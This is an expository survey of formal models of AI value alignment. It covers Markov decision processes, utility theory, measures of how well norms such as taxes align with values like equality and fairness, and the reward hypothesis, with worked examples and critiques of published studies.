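# Formal Models of Value Alignment: Sequential Decision Problems and Preference Aggregation

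## What are the parts of a formal model of value alignment?

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial systems act in accordance with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides it into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. A formal model of value alignment is an attempt to state the problem mathematically. It specifies the situations a machine can be in, the actions it can take in each, and scores for how well the results serve one or more human values. Researchers can use such a model to compute whether one rule serves safety better than another, or to prove what follows when several people's values conflict.

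Most of these models share a few parts, which come from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

### A car with three states

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, use a self-driving car as a small example. The car is in one of three states, Safe, Unsafe or Accident, and has two actions, Drive Slow and Drive Fast. A transition is a move from one state to the next after an action, and they give probabilities for three transitions. Driving slow in Safe keeps the car in Safe with probability 0.9. Driving fast moves it from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.8, and from Unsafe to Accident with probability 0.6.

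To calculate with the example, we assume that slow driving from Safe leads to Unsafe the remaining tenth of the time, and that fast driving otherwise leaves the state unchanged. We also assume that slow driving from Unsafe returns the car to Safe half the time and otherwise changes nothing, and that an accident ends the trip.

Now add rewards. A reward is the score for one step: say +1 for a step that ends in Safe, 0 for one that ends in Unsafe and −10 for one that ends in Accident. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make a Markov decision process, or MDP. The word "Markov" marks one restriction: the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and the car's earlier history makes no difference. (Barez and Torr call their own model an MDP too, though it has no rewards. They score changes in preference between states instead.)

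The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each further step into the future:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A trip that goes from Safe to Safe, then to Unsafe, then to Accident earns rewards of 1, 0 and −10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−10) = −7.1. With γ = 0.3, it is 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the same trip has a slightly positive return despite the accident. The choice of discount factor therefore involves an ethical judgement. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that different ways of discounting imply different views of how much moral priority the present has over the future. They set γ = 1 in their experiments, which are short enough not to need discounting.

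A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Since the transitions involve chance, one policy can produce many different trips, and what matters is the expected return. The value function supplies it, state by state. For the policy "always drive slow" and γ = 0.9, the value of Safe satisfies

V(Safe) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 V(Safe)) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 V(Unsafe)),

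and Unsafe has a similar equation. Solving the pair gives about 8.44 for Safe and 7.81 for Unsafe. "Always drive fast" gives −7.99 and −9.38. A related quantity, the action-value function Q, scores a single action followed by a given policy: one fast step from Safe and slow driving ever after has an expected return of 7.34, about 1.1 less than never speeding at all. A fast step from Unsafe does worse still. No single departure from slow driving helps, and in an MDP that is enough to make the policy optimal.

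### Two meanings of "value"

The 8.44 is a value in the reinforcement learning sense, which by itself has nothing to do with ethics. If the rewards had been for speed, the value function would have measured expected speed. A human value is something a person holds to be good, such as equality or safety. The two senses cause enough confusion that McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, had to screen out articles that used "values" in a sense with no social or ethical content.

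Human values are also vaguer than rewards. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe them as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose exact meaning shifts with context. Their example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help and never offer it. This did not suit a community that supported older people, who mostly ask for help, so it settled on an even division of work among the volunteers. Before a machine can compute with fairness, somebody has to define a measure of how far each behaviour serves it, which is called a grounding of the value.

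Many alignment papers do not say what they mean by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. The second figure is more reliable, because the raters agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper made that substitution, but only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. The sample also grew out of four highly cited papers centred on learning from human feedback, so it represents that part of the field better than the rest.

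### Preferences and utility

A preference relation is a ranking that specifies, for any two options, whether a person likes the first at least as well as the second. A utility function represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred options.

Utilities can be measured on an ordinal or a cardinal scale. On an ordinal scale only their order matters, so a passenger who prefers Safe to Unsafe and Unsafe to Accident could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. These two sets can rank options differently when outcomes are uncertain. If the passenger can choose between Unsafe for certain and a coin toss between Safe and Accident, both options have an expected utility of 2 under the first set, but the coin toss has an expected utility of 50.5 under the second, compared with 2 for Unsafe. Expected returns therefore need a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between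 utilities also matter. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms of consistency, there is a cardinal utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does.

That function is not unique. Replacing every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes each expected utility E[U] to aE[U] + b. The order of the options stays the same, and so does every choice. Multiplying all the car's rewards by ten turns 8.44 into 84.4 and −7.99 into −79.9, and slow driving still ranks higher.

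Adding a constant to each step's reward can change which policy is best, because a policy can affect how many steps there are. If we subtract 20 from every reward in the car example, driving slowly loses about 20 a step forever, and its expected return from Safe is −191.6. Driving fast now has a higher expected return, −59.8, because the crash ends the losses.

The unit of measurement is arbitrary for one person's utility function, but it matters when two functions are added together. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of two ethical theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". Adding them gives the second a million times the weight for no moral reason.

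Even in a small example, changing the units of one score can reverse a choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, although efficiency alone would favour the city. If time is measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores double. With the same weights, the totals become −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, so the model now selects the city route even though nothing about the traveller has changed.

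### Four choices

Anyone who builds a model from these parts has to make four decisions, and most differences between models come from one of them.

The modeller has to decide what to judge. One option is a norm, a rule that permits or forbids actions or changes their outcomes. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give the example of a 20% income tax, under which receiving a salary leads to a state with only 80% of the salary added. They then measure how far such a norm leads to states that people prefer. Other researchers judge a single action in a state, a whole policy, or a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines alignment with a value as a ranking of trajectories and introduces numbers only afterwards. The choice matters because judgements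 at different levels can conflict. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that an action with a negative reward is bad locally but may still be the right one if it belongs to the optimal policy.

A formal model must also specify what kind of mathematical object a human value is. Sierra and colleagues represent a value as a preference between pairs of states, with a strength from −1 to 1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a separate reward function for each value. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat a value as a constraint. The machine maximises the utility of its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, subject to a formula in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) that prohibits certain classes of behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik argue against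 combining everything into one reward, since a single number leaves only one respect in which an action can be good. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good because it gives pleasure and bad because it harms the lungs, but a model with one reward cannot represent these separately.

The values may be known from the start, or the machine may have to learn them from what people choose or say. A model with several values, or several people's values, also needs a way to combine them, such as an average, a weighted sum, a strict order of priority, or a vote.

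| Model | What it judges | What a human value is | Known or learned | How several combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra and colleagues | Norms | A preference between states | Known | An average, with other formulas allowed |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Trajectories, step by step | A reward function | Learned | A weighted sum |
| Makarova and Abbas | Policies | A constraint | Known | Maximise the mission's utility within the constraint |
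| Ecoffet and Lehman | Actions and their immediate outcomes | A score from an ethical theory | Known | A sum weighted by degree of belief, or a vote |

### Two research traditions

The first row of the table covers research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs and people interact under common rules. Researchers in this field start from norms and ask which rules a community should adopt given its values. They usually specify those values in advance, often drawing on the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values.

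The other tradition comes from machine learning and starts from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. Human values enter these models only through what people do or choose, and the values seldom have names.

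The two groups use "value alignment" to mean rather different things. McKinlay and colleagues found that some authors meant the coordination of objective functions between human and machine, while others meant preferences among norms. Some work combines the two traditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, take named values from the first and learn their rewards with the methods of the second.

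### Outcomes, actions and reasons

Both traditions are mostly consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Sierra and colleagues list this among their assumptions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, surveying work on machines that reason about values, call consequentialism by far the most used ethical theory. In machine learning, the assumption tends to be built into the methods. Gabriel observes that a program that maximises reward over time under uncertainty has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness. Rights are harder to fit into this framework, because a right forbids doing certain things to a person however much others would gain.

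In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to a more basic assumption, that preferences can represent human values at all. They argue that a preference is a thin concept, because it records that one option is better than another but not why. Values such as honesty or health are thick, in that they describe a thing as well as commend it, and people construct their preferences from them. For example, two passengers may both want the car to drive slowly, one from fear of accidents and the other to enjoy the view. If they were offered a fast and very safe train through a tunnel, the first might take it and the second refuse, but their identical preferences about the car would not predict this difference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a system's objective may pick up social pressures and arbitrary goals that are not properly values, and proposes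 thick models of value as the remedy.

Defenders of the formal models can answer at least the charge of consequentialism, because a reward can depend on the action as well as on the state that follows. A modeller can therefore penalise a lie whatever its consequences. Osman and d'Inverno make this point about their own framework, in which a property such as "lying is never acceptable" applies to the act itself. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise write rule-based ethics as a score on actions. The practice is common. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted the papers they reviewed by ethical theory and listed about a dozen as consequentialist and a dozen as rule-based. However, they defined "rule-based" broadly enough to include papers that codified social norms and then optimised a utility function.

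The reply seems right that the mathematics does not require anyone to consider only outcomes. But a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If a lie carries a penalty of 10 and earns a reward of 11, a machine that maximises its return will lie, and a larger penalty only raises the reward needed to make it do so. A constraint like the one Makarova and Abbas use avoids this because it rules out the behaviour before rewards and penalties are added up.

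A score on lying doesn't explain what a lie is or why it is wrong, so none of this answers the complaint about thinness. But the critics and the modellers disagree less than they seem to about how to combine values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages: evaluate the options under each value separately, combine the evaluations where possible, then decide. They name reinforcement learning with several reward functions, one per value, as a possible way to build this. But they deny that the second stage always produces an answer, whereas a weighted sum ranks any two options. A person who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country with no political freedom may find neither option better, nor the two equally good. In that case, no set of weights correctly represents the person's values.

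## How is the alignment of a norm with a value measured?

The simplest problem in this field involves one norm and one value, such as whether a given tax serves equality and whether it does so better than another tax. Sierra and colleagues first presented a measure for this at a workshop in 2019. It averages a person's preferences over everything that can happen while the norm is in force. Later researchers have kept the general idea but changed most of its components.

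### From preferences to a degree of alignment

This model represents the world as a labelled transition system. Like an MDP, it has states, actions and transitions, but it specifies only which moves are possible, without probabilities or rewards.

Prf(s, s′) is a person's preference between two states with respect to one value, on the scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if s′ is better than s, negative if s′ is worse and 0 if the two are equally good. Someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay. Sierra and colleagues suggest that Prf(s, s′) should depend on how far the relevant properties (equal salaries, equal parental leave) hold in each state, but they leave the formula to the modeller.

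Applying a norm produces what they call a normative world, in which some actions lead to different states or have become impossible. A path is a chain of transitions in that world, each starting where the previous one ended. The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is then

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over all transitions of all paths) ÷ (total number of those transitions).

A positive result means that, on average, moves under the norm lead to states the person prefers. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their degrees. Since Prf belongs to one person, so does the result, and the same tax can be well aligned with equality for one citizen and badly aligned for another. (A modeller can also combine the preferences of several people, or for several values, before taking the average.)

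All but the smallest worlds have too many paths to list. Two players with two actions each can produce more than a million different histories in ten rounds. Sierra and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo estimate. A program draws x random paths of a fixed length l, adds up the preferences along them and divides by x × l.

The formula gives every transition the same weight. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and suggest that a modeller who knows the probabilities should use them. But the simplification is a serious limitation because, on their account, norms work through incentives. A fine, for example, is supposed to make some actions rarer. An equally weighted average can reflect a norm's effect on where an action leads, but not its effect on how often people choose that action.

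### Three taxes and four readings of equality

The experiment uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. The state of the world is the pair of the players' totals so far. The three norms are no tax, an incremental tax that takes more from larger gains, and a proportional tax of one third.

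| Gain in a round | Kept with no tax | Kept with the incremental tax | Kept with the one-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

People mean different things by equality, so Sierra and colleagues wrote four preference functions for it. The strictest depends only on inequality, measured as the gap between the two players' totals divided by the larger total. Its preference for a move is the inequality before the move minus the inequality after it. Two moderate functions combine equality with the player's own gain. The last counts only that gain, as a share of the player's new total, so it has little to do with equality.

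To illustrate the strict reading, suppose that two players, Ana and Ben, both cooperate in the first round and only Ben defects in the second. With no tax, their totals go from (0, 0) to (6, 6) to (6, 15), and final inequality is 9/15 = 0.60. With the incremental tax, the final totals are (3, 7) and inequality is 4/7, or about 0.57. With the one-third tax, the final totals are (4, 10) and inequality is 6/10 = 0.60. If we count the start as perfectly equal, the first move has a preference of 0 in every case, and the second has preferences of −0.60, −0.57 and −0.60, respectively. The averages over the two moves are −0.30, −0.29 and −0.30.

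So the incremental tax is slightly better aligned with equality. The one-third tax has no effect on equality, because a proportional tax shrinks both totals by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The full experiment sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds each. In most of the set-ups, one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. On the strict reading, the incremental tax came first in all of these. On the two moderate readings, the three taxes tied, except where Ben always defected, when the incremental tax came first again. On the last reading, having no tax was always best or tied for best. When both players chose at random, all three taxes tied on every reading. Sierra and colleagues explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society anyway.

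They report only how the taxes rank, so the reader has to work out the size of the differences, some of which are tiny. If Ana always cooperates and Ben defects in five rounds out of ten, the alignment under the strict reading is −0.060 with no tax and −0.057 with the incremental tax, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Some of the reported orders also don't follow from the printed formulas, at least if both players start with nothing. One example is the tie under random play. In any history, the incremental tax leaves inequality no higher than it would be without a tax, and usually lower. After ten random rounds, expected inequality is about 0.28 with no tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax. The resulting difference in alignment, about 0.004, is larger than the one in the previous example, where the experiment did rank the incremental tax first. The own-gain reading has a similar problem. When Ana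 always cooperates, she keeps 6 or 0 per round with no tax, 4 or 0 with the one-third tax and 3 or 0 with the incremental tax. These payoffs differ only in scale, so a formula that uses only ratios should score them equally, but the reported order puts no tax first, the one-third tax second and the incremental tax last.

One of the moderate readings does not match its description. It is supposed to favour personal gain only if equality does not fall, but its formula is half of Ana's proportional gain minus half of Ben's. If both hold 6 and Ana defects while Ben cooperates, the totals become (15, 6) and inequality rises from 0 to 0.60, yet the formula gives Ana a preference of +0.3 for the move.

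These slips don't affect the definition of alignment, but because of them the experiment is best read as an illustration. A more serious limitation is that the players never react to the taxes, because they either move at random or always make the same move. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, and so do two defectors. The tax therefore removes the whole benefit of cooperating, and real players might well stop cooperating.

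### The same measure for a car

Barez and Torr adopted nearly all of this model, including the preference function, the normative world and the example of the 20% income tax. Their formal definition of an MDP omits both transition probabilities and rewards, so it actually describes a labelled transition system.

Their self-driving car example includes probabilities, but the alignment formula does not use them. They compare two norms, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe", with respect to safety. Under the slow norm, they consider paths on which the car stays in Safe, so the preference never changes and the alignment is 0. Under the fast norm, the car can go from Safe to Unsafe, a drop of 0.2, and from there to Accident, a further drop of 0.4. Averaging over four possible paths, which they do not list, they get about −0.22, so the slow norm is better aligned with safety, as it should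 be.

Slow driving wins partly because the calculation leaves out the one time in ten when it does not keep the car in Safe. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations with this car, that the car then ends up in Unsafe, and that fast driving leaves it in Safe two times in ten. On a trip of a single step, each norm now has two possible transitions, one to Safe with a preference of 0 and one to Unsafe with a preference of −0.2. With equal weights, both norms score −0.1, because they differ only in how likely each transition is. With the probabilities included, slow driving scores 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 and fast driving scores 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16.

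Barez and Torr also average differently from Sierra and colleagues, apparently unintentionally. Sierra and colleagues average over all transitions pooled together, while Barez and Torr average along each path and then across paths. Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single step at −0.4 and one with three steps at 0. Pooling gives −0.4/4 = −0.1, while averaging per path gives (−0.4 + 0)/2 = −0.2. The choice of method can therefore reverse a comparison. A rival norm that scores −0.15 at every step would lose under pooling but win under per-path averaging. The two methods agree when all paths have the same length, as they do in the Monte Carlo version, but differ when bad events cut a path short, as accidents tend to.

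Barez and Torr are frank about the weaknesses of the formalism. They list the following:

- Real environments are often neither deterministic nor Markovian, and the model might need probabilistic transitions or states that the machine observes only in part.
- Listing every path is infeasible in a large state space.
- Preferences may not be additive, so adding them up along a path may be wrong.
- Different ways of combining people's preferences, such as a utilitarian and an egalitarian one, can give very different results.
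- The model has no way to express uncertainty about preferences, or change in norms and values.
- Nobody had tested it empirically. They suggest trying it on data from the European Values Study, a large survey.

### When the sum collapses

There is another weakness, which is not on that list and comes from the arithmetic. The natural way to build Prf is to give each state a score g(s) for how well it serves the value, and to let the preference for a move be the gain in score, g(s′) − g(s). The strict reading of equality has this form. So does the car example, with scores of 0 for Safe, −0.2 for Unsafe and −0.6 for Accident. But then the sum along a path of l steps is

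[g(s₁) − g(s₀)] + [g(s₂) − g(s₁)] + … + [g(s_l) − g(s_{l−1})] = g(s_l) − g(s₀).

Each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its terms cancel, and only the terms for the first and last states remain.

A car that stays in Safe for the whole path therefore scores 0, as does one that stays in Accident. The measure captures only how much the state improves or worsens, not how good it is. A society that has always been equal gets the same score as one that has always been grossly unequal.

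The average also approaches zero as the path gets longer, so the norm is rated closer to neutral. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1 in size, and the average over l steps cannot exceed 1/l in size. For a car that crashes in its second step, the average is −0.6/2 = −0.3. If the path continues for another 98 steps with the car still wrecked, the average becomes −0.6/100 = −0.006.

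This cancellation is harmless for ranking norms if every path has the same length and starting point. Dividing by l and subtracting g(s₀) then affect all norms alike, so the measure ranks them by the average score of their final states, which is a reasonable criterion. Problems arise when someone reads the number itself as a degree of alignment, compares results for paths of different lengths, or averages equality with a second value whose preferences do not cancel. Over ten rounds, the strict equality score can only lie between −0.1 and 0, while a score for personal gain can be many times larger and would dominate a plain average of the two.

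A modeller can also avoid the collapse by choosing a Prf that is not a difference of scores, since the definition does not specify a formula.

### Scoring the state instead of the change

That is what Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, did in a second study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They kept the averaging formula but made the preference for equality depend only on the state that a move leads to:

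Prf(s, s′) = 1 − 2 × |x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′),

where x′ and y′ are the two totals after the move. Perfect equality gives 1, and a state in which one player has everything gives −1. Their reason was practical. The game starts from perfect equality, so they found it more useful to track the disparity that builds up than to compare consecutive states. In the game between Ana and Ben with no tax, the two moves now score 1 and 0.14, for an average of 0.57. Lasting inequality now costs something in every round. On the other hand, Prf is no longer a preference between two states in the original sense, because a move from a perfectly equal state to another equally good one scores 1 where it used to score 0.

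In the same study, Montes and Sierra also account for the players' behaviour. They define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can raise their own alignment by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium with alignment in place of payoffs. They first consider players who cooperate with a fixed probability. If both players care about equality, every pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, including the pair in which both always defect. If both care about personal gain, the only equilibrium is constant defection, although both would be better off if they always cooperated. The result is the same if one cares about gain and the other about equality, because the first defects and the second defects too to keep the outcome equal. Alignment with equality can therefore be high even when everyone is poorer than they need to be.

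In Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, they dropped preferences between consecutive states altogether and looked only at the final state of a path. The journal version, Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, turns this into a definition. Each value v has a function f_v that scores any state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a set of norms N is the expected score of the state in which a path ends:

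Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state of a path under N)].

This is an expected value, so more probable paths carry more weight. Under the new definition, a wrecked car scores badly however long it stays wrecked, and a car that stays safe scores well. When Prf is a difference of state scores and all paths have the same length, the old measure already ranked norms by their final states, so the new definition changes the ranking less than it may appear to.

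It likewise ignores every state between the first and the last. Nine years of famine followed by one good harvest score the same as ten good harvests if the modeller ends the path after the tenth year. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead score every state along the path and take the average or the minimum, but they do not pursue this.

### Searching for the best norms

Once a modeller can score norms, a computer can search for norms that score well. The 2022 study does this for a simulated society of 200 people, who each start with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In each round they pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to them. Ten of the 200 always try to evade the tax. At every step the program sorts the population by wealth into five groups of 40.

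Four norms with twelve adjustable numbers govern the system: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half), and the extra fine. The study scores a state's equality as 1 minus twice its Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. It bases fairness on the punishment of evaders, scoring a state 1 if all the evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none are.

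The search uses a genetic algorithm that keeps 100 candidate sets of norms and estimates the alignment of each from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. It then blends the parameters of the better candidates to make new ones, and repeats the process. Montes and Sierra used it to optimize for each value alone, for a formula that multiplies the two scores, and for the lower of the two alignments.

| Target of the search | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness |
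|---|---|---|
| None (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The two scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms found for equality set tax rates between 20% and 35% for every group and distribute the fund fairly evenly. Almost everyone ends up with similar wealth, so a little unpaid tax is enough to make most of the evaders the richest people in the society.

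The norms found for fairness are stranger. They take 1% from the poorest group and 72% and 66% from the two richest, and return only 2% of the fund to the poorest. Hardly any money then reaches the bottom group, so nobody who falls into it can get out, whether or not they evade taxes. The group has 40 places and there are only ten evaders, so even with a perfect fairness score, at least 30 of the people in it have paid their taxes, and the score does not take them into account. A search of this kind optimises the formula it is given, and this formula captures only a small part of what people mean by fairness.

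The study measures how much each norm contributes to alignment with the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint profit among the members of a team. The method adds the four norms one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each norm with the average change in alignment when it is added. Until then, the norm has neutral settings, such as a tax rate of zero. Montes and Sierra prove that the four credits add up to the total improvement over a baseline in which nothing changes. For equality, the improvement is 0.61, of which the tax rates account for 0.50. For fairness, it is 1.52, and the sharing of the fund (0.45) contributes about as much as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42). Much of the punishment of evaders therefore comes from how the fund is shared, which also hurts honest people.

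The search stops as soon as it finds a candidate that scores above 0.9, so the norms that scored 0.95 and 0.93 are very good but not necessarily the best. Here too, behaviour is fixed, so the evaders always try to evade and the others always pay, whether the rate is 1% or 72%. Montes and Sierra fixed behaviour to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how people decide.

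Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) used multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to extend the search to several values at once and to populations whose members differ.

### Choosing norms without a simulation

All of these methods need a model of what happens after a norm comes into force. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes a method that does not need one, because a policy maker states directly how far each candidate norm promotes or demotes each value. For example, a rule that requires senior officials to report their meetings promotes transparency and demotes security. The method gives more weight to values that the society ranks higher, then adds up the weighted degrees of promotion and demotion to score each norm. An optimiser then searches for the set of norms with the highest total score, excluding sets in which two norms contradict each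 other or one makes another redundant.

A policy maker can derive the degrees from judgements about the actions a norm regulates, instead of simply guessing them. An obligation to do something praiseworthy then promotes the value, and a prohibition of the same action demotes it. Someone still has to supply those judgements, however. Montes and Sierra object that the degrees enter the calculation without further justification, and hold that we can judge how much a norm supports a value only from its outcomes. This seems right for a norm such as a tax, whose effect on equality the designer does not know. It is less convincing for a norm such as a ban on lying, which many people would say serves honesty whatever happens next. Simulating the outcomes also involves guesswork, since someone has to decide how the simulated people behave.

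Another reason Serramia and colleagues came to distrust their own method is that adding up scores allows many minor norms to beat one important norm. Suppose safety has a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 1. A norm that fully promotes safety scores 3. Four norms that each fully promote convenience score 4 together, so if they are incompatible with the safety norm, the optimiser drops the safety norm. They now recommend a method without numbers. It ranks norms by the most important values they promote, and then ranks sets of norms by the best norms they contain, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letters. No number of convenience norms can then outweigh the safety norm. The method is also easier for the policy maker, who only has to label which values a norm promotes instead of justifying a degree such as 0.6.

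### What researchers still cannot measure

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, consider the measurement problem open despite the many definitions available. They study systems in which people and organisations act together with software agents. They define such a system as being in value-norm equilibrium when its members' values and the norms that govern it align with each other. Their paper is a research agenda, with no formula and no experiment. It lists metrics for the degree to which norms promote or demote values among the things the field lacks, although Sierra and colleagues set out to provide such metrics seven years earlier.

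Researchers disagree mostly about what a modeller may assume. The earlier measures take the preference function or the state score as given. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that norms are explicit rules, but people's values are often hidden and must be inferred from behaviour, which makes the two hard to compare. They propose looking for indirect signs of misalignment, such as repeated violations, open challenges to a norm, falling trust in institutions, or people's emotional reactions to enforcement. A single violation may be noise, but a pattern of them suggests that the norm is no longer aligned with people's values.

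They also want separate indices for individuals, for groups and for change over time. An average over a whole society can be high while a minority does badly, as when a person with lung disease has to work among colleagues who don't wear masks. The metrics should also distinguish people who follow a norm because they agree with it from people who follow it because they fear the penalty. None of the models above can make that distinction, because their agents have no reasons for obeying or disobeying. The ten tax evaders come closest, but they would evade any tax, so their evasion isn't a response to a particular norm.

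## Can a reward function state what people value?

Measures of norm alignment assign scores to states or to moves between them. Reinforcement learning expresses goals entirely through the reward, and much of the field assumes that this loses nothing. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that make up intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward hypothesis one of the field's dogmas.

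If the reward hypothesis is true, a designer who cannot express a value as a reward has just not found the right reward yet. Researchers now know fairly precisely which conditions must hold for the hypothesis to be true.

### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a preference among histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the machine observes and does. Since outcomes involve chance, the preference must also rank gambles among histories. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require four things of it:

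- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

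A preference that obeys all four has a utility function u, here defined on histories. To turn u into rewards, we can set the reward for each step to the utility that the step adds, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

The catch is that such a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, while the reward in an MDP depends only on the latest step. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

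u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

(The official version uses only gambles. When γ(t) = 1, for example, the person must be indifferent between a coin toss between t·A and B and a coin toss between t·B and A.) Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is a discounted return in which the step t earns the reward u(t). Their theorem establishes the equivalence in both directions: a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind represent it. The discount factor may vary from step to step, which is more generous than the usual MDP. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, so adding a constant can change the ranking, as it did for the car.

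Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already studied a series of increasingly strict conditions on preferences. Under the strictest, a path's utility depends only on where it starts and ends, and equals the change in a score assigned to each state. The early measure of norm alignment takes the same form when preferences are differences between scores.

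Under the fifth axiom, the past cannot change what is worth doing next. But suppose, for example, that whether a machine returns a book matters only if it promised to. Let t be making the promise, A returning the book and B keeping the book. Then u(A) − u(B) is 0 and u(t·A) − u(t·B) is not, so no γ(t) satisfies the equation. Gratitude, desert and taking turns depend on the past in the same way.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

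Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the other end. A designer, Alice, knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, and looks for a Markov reward that conveys it. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each must have a higher expected return from the starting state than every policy outside the set. (In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie.)
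- A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- A ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, such as one that puts reaching the goal safely within thirty steps first.

They prove that each kind includes a task that no Markov reward can express in some environment. A small example shows why.

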